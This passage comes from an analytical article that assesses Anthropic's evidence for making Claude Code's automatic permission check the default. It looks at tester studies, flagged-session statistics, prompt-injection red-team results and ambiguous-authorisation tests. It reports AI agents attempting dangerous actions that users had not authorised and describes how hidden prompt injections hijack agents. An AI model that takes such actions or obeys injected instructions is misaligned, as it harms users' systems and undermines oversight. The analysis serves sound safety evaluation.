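The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed the same. Showing people fewer prompts probably wouldn't have fixed the old system, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

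The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone protecting their employer's database might read each request more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Real users could therefore block a higher or lower share of dangerous commands than the testers' 13.6%, though they would have to block more than six times as many as the testers did to match the check.

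A bigger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides much less information about actions that look like sensible steps but go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, the check's 89% would be about as uncertain as 18 successes out of 20. That has an interval from 68% to 99%, and even 68% is five times the testers' rate.

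### Selection by flagging

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

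These sessions came from people doing their own work, unlike those in the tester study. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, while users' risk depends on the share of all sessions. The table shows two invented situations that would both produce Anthropic's figures, assuming that every seriously harmful session gets a flag.

| | Manual | Auto mode, if flagged equally often | Auto mode, if flagged more often |
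|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 63 |
| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Harm as a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.024% | 0.063% |

In the last column, auto mode is no safer than manual review and looks safer only because its flagged group includes more harmless sessions. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions that might trigger a flag. If auto mode sessions are flagged less often than manual ones, Anthropic's figures understate the benefit. The company could settle the question by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

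Users had also chosen which mode to use, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes changes themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, so they will have more harm even if both safeguards are equally good.

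Anthropic does not give the number of sessions either. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the difference of 3.9 percentage points would have an interval from about 2.1 to 5.7. With 200 in each, the interval would just include zero. The result is modest evidence in favour of auto mode, and it would be much weaker evidence if the tester study had not also favoured it.

### Real actions that went too far

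Anthropic had published a less favourable figure in March. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised, and the check missed 9 of them (17%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 30%). Anthropic called this "the honest number". It has since strengthened the check, so the current rate may be lower.

These cases are closer to the everyday risk than planted commands are, but they can't be used to compare the check with people. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Every refused action is one that a person caught, so people's success rate in this sample would depend on how Anthropic selected the cases.

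In the same evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Even at this low rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work", but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. Some surely were, and one Gusto employee said the check made sense whenever it stopped him.

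Anthropic also describes three serious mistakes that the check stopped inside the company, including an attempt to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of its computing cluster. These cases show that the check can prevent major damage, but not how often it does or how many similar mistakes it missed.

### No successes in 720 attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 such scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs tried each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode.

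A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small values of p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. The upper bound is therefore about

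p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 attempts it gives 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But the rule assumes the attempts are independent, and ten runs of one scenario are not. If Claude recognises a trick on the first run, it will probably recognise it on the other nine. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently Claude handles that trick, but provides little information about tricks that nobody tested. If all ten runs of each scenario have the same outcome, there are only 72 independent results, and the upper bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

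The 720 attempts probably count as somewhere between 72 and 720 independent ones. A standard formula divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.3%. Trajectory Labs would have needed about 720 different scenarios to bring the bound down to 0.4% whatever the correlation. Even then, the bound would apply only to similar attacks. The attacks tested had been optimised against an older Claude model, so attackers who adapt to the current models might succeed more often.

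The test could at least detect a weakness in a comparable product, which makes a clean result more convincing. The same scenarios succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Codex's automatic review on.

However, the result is very weak evidence about the check itself. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If it made 720 attempts against each of three models, that is 2 successes in 2,160. The models resisted nearly every attack, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. Nobody tested whether human reviewers would have stopped the attacks.

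In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) cautiously welcomed the launch. He accepted that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result, and would rather run agents where they have no access to anything that could do serious harm.

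Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the check a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, which could therefore have tuned the check to them. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original had missed 12% of that set too, the strengthened check would have missed about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

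### Who the average user is

The baseline for judging auto mode changed between March and August. When Anthropic introduced the preview, it compared auto mode with skipping all permission checks, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. It wrote that a 17% miss rate would be a substantial improvement for people who skipped the checks but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. By August, the comparison was with an average user clicking through prompts.

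That is a reasonable comparison for a default setting, which mostly affects people who never change it. But "clicking through" already describes someone who isn't paying much attention. Anthropic cites as support that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

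Independent research suggests that many users are careless about permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative, and developers who consider themselves careful may not admit to every lapse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. Anthropic's tester study is therefore unusually valuable, but there is little other research to check it against.

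Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all actions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is, but they show that the prompts often offered no protection. For people who had turned off all checks, auto mode was almost certainly safer, although Anthropic didn't switch users who had set their own default unless they agreed.

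An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose one person in ten blocks 95% of dangerous actions and everyone else blocks about 4.6%. Together they would block 13.6%, the same as the testers. Auto mode would let through far fewer dangerous actions for most users, but more than twice as many for the careful tenth. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether the testers were all equally careless or a few were very careful.

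Careful users can switch back to manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. This makes the new default much easier to defend than a mandatory setting would be. But careful users still have to notice the change and opt out, and some may take "as safe or safer" to mean safer for them.

### Harm per action and harm per user

The tester study measured harm per dangerous action. The total harm to a user also depends on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts and how much damage each one does:

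harm per user = dangerous attempts × share let through × average damage

If the average damage stays the same, auto mode increases total harm only if dangerous attempts rise by a larger factor than the share let through falls. Compared with the testers, the break-even point is 910/116, so attempts per user would have to rise nearly eightfold. The table shows how the break-even point depends on how careful the user is, assuming that the check always lets through 11%.

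| Dangerous actions the user would block | Let through by the user, per 100 | Let through by the check, per 100 | Rise in attempts at which total harm is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 95 | 11 | 8.6 times |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 86 | 11 | 7.8 times |
| 50% | 50 | 11 | 4.5 times |
| 89% | 11 | 11 | None |
| 95% | 5 | 11 | Attempts would have to fall by 55% |

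Agents seem to get more work done in auto mode. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the check would let through about 14 dangerous actions for every 86 that the testers would have approved, or 84% fewer. People who adopted auto mode early may have been more productive anyway, so its real effect on output may be smaller.

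Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions, another of Anthropic's figures. This doesn't mean that Claude does nine times as much work, since much of the change is that it no longer stops to ask. If it did make nine times as many dangerous attempts, total harm would rise by about 15%, even compared with the testers.

Some people may still come fairly close to the break-even point. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Suppose he previously ran one session for 8 hours a day and now runs four, plus one for 7 hours overnight. His agents would work 39 hours a day instead of 8, or about 4.9 times as long. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, total harm would still fall by more than a third compared with an average tester, but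 it would rise slightly for a user who would have blocked half of the dangerous actions.

The 11% miss rate is also uncertain. If the check missed 17% of dangerous actions, as it did with the real cases in March, the break-even point against the testers would drop from 7.8 to about 5. At a 30% miss rate, the upper end of the interval for those cases, the break-even point would be below 3. These figures assume that people would catch subtle dangers at the same low rate as obvious ones, which nobody has measured.

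The average damage could change too. A user who has just approved a bad command may notice the result within minutes, while an agent working overnight can build on its mistake for hours. Users may also give riskier tasks to an agent that they believe is well supervised. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning new users to manual approval or auto mode and comparing serious harm per user, counting everything their agents do. It could also report harm per completed task, since some people may accept slightly more total harm in return for getting much more work done.

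Keeping manual approval would not have avoided the harm, because users were already approving dangerous actions. A regulator who delays a new drug at least spares patients its side effects, but delaying this switch would have left most users with manual approval, which missed six out of seven obvious dangers in Anthropic's own test. That weakens the case for demanding near certainty before the switch, but it does not justify switching without measuring the effects.

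### Later tests on ambiguous requests

In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had found a much higher miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks and attributed it to the different workload. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test a newer version of Claude Code and two competitors.

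Claude Code's check missed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, or 54%, with an interval from about 33% to 74%. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, the check missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. Like the repeated prompt injection runs, these repeats show how much the check's decisions vary, but they don't add new actions to the sample.

The check blocked 46% of the actions it should have blocked, but it also wrongly blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%), and the difference was not significant. Yang and colleagues say only that they found no significant evidence that the check could distinguish the two kinds of action. A non-significant result from a small test is weak evidence against a safeguard, just as it is weak evidence of safety, so this one doesn't show that the check can't distinguish them. With so few actions, the test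 had less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

Most of the unauthorised actions broke rules that the user's request had never stated. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude had the rules from the start, it proposed no unauthorised actions in 128 tasks, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a rate of up to about 2.3%.

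These tasks are unusually ambiguous, so 54% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use. The researchers also didn't measure how well people would have done. A user knows what they meant by a request, and may notice that the agent is about to delete a colleague's files even though the request didn't specify whose. If users blocked more than 46% of such actions, they would outperform the check. If they blocked only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the check would still block a larger share, but just as many actions would get through if attempts rose by 60%.

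### From coding to most Claude apps

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its test results to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but acknowledged that the published data were "specifically for Claude Code". By December, the Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the usual starting mode for all plans in recent versions, but suggested manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

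The coding data may not apply to the other apps, because the dangerous actions and the people reviewing them are different. In Claude's browser extension, for example, users can approve each action themselves or let Anthropic's automatic review do it. A harmful action there might be sending a private document to the wrong person. Many people who would approve a dangerous command without reading it might stop that, because it is much easier to understand than a line of code.

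Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. In Claude Code's own data, they reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. Users often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but people clearly do read some of what Claude shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which approval prompts didn't give users enough information to judge the effects. If other apps show clearer requests, manual approval may work better in them than it did for the testers.

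Some enthusiastic users of auto mode already make an exception for communication. The Nuro engineer uses it for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work, he approves each action himself. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic could repeat the tester study for each major app without much expense. If people blocked half of the planted dangerous actions and the check blocked 89%, a study of about 25 decisions by people and 25 by the check would have roughly 90% power to detect the difference. If people were nearly as good as the check, the study would need to be larger, but there would also be much less reason to change the default.
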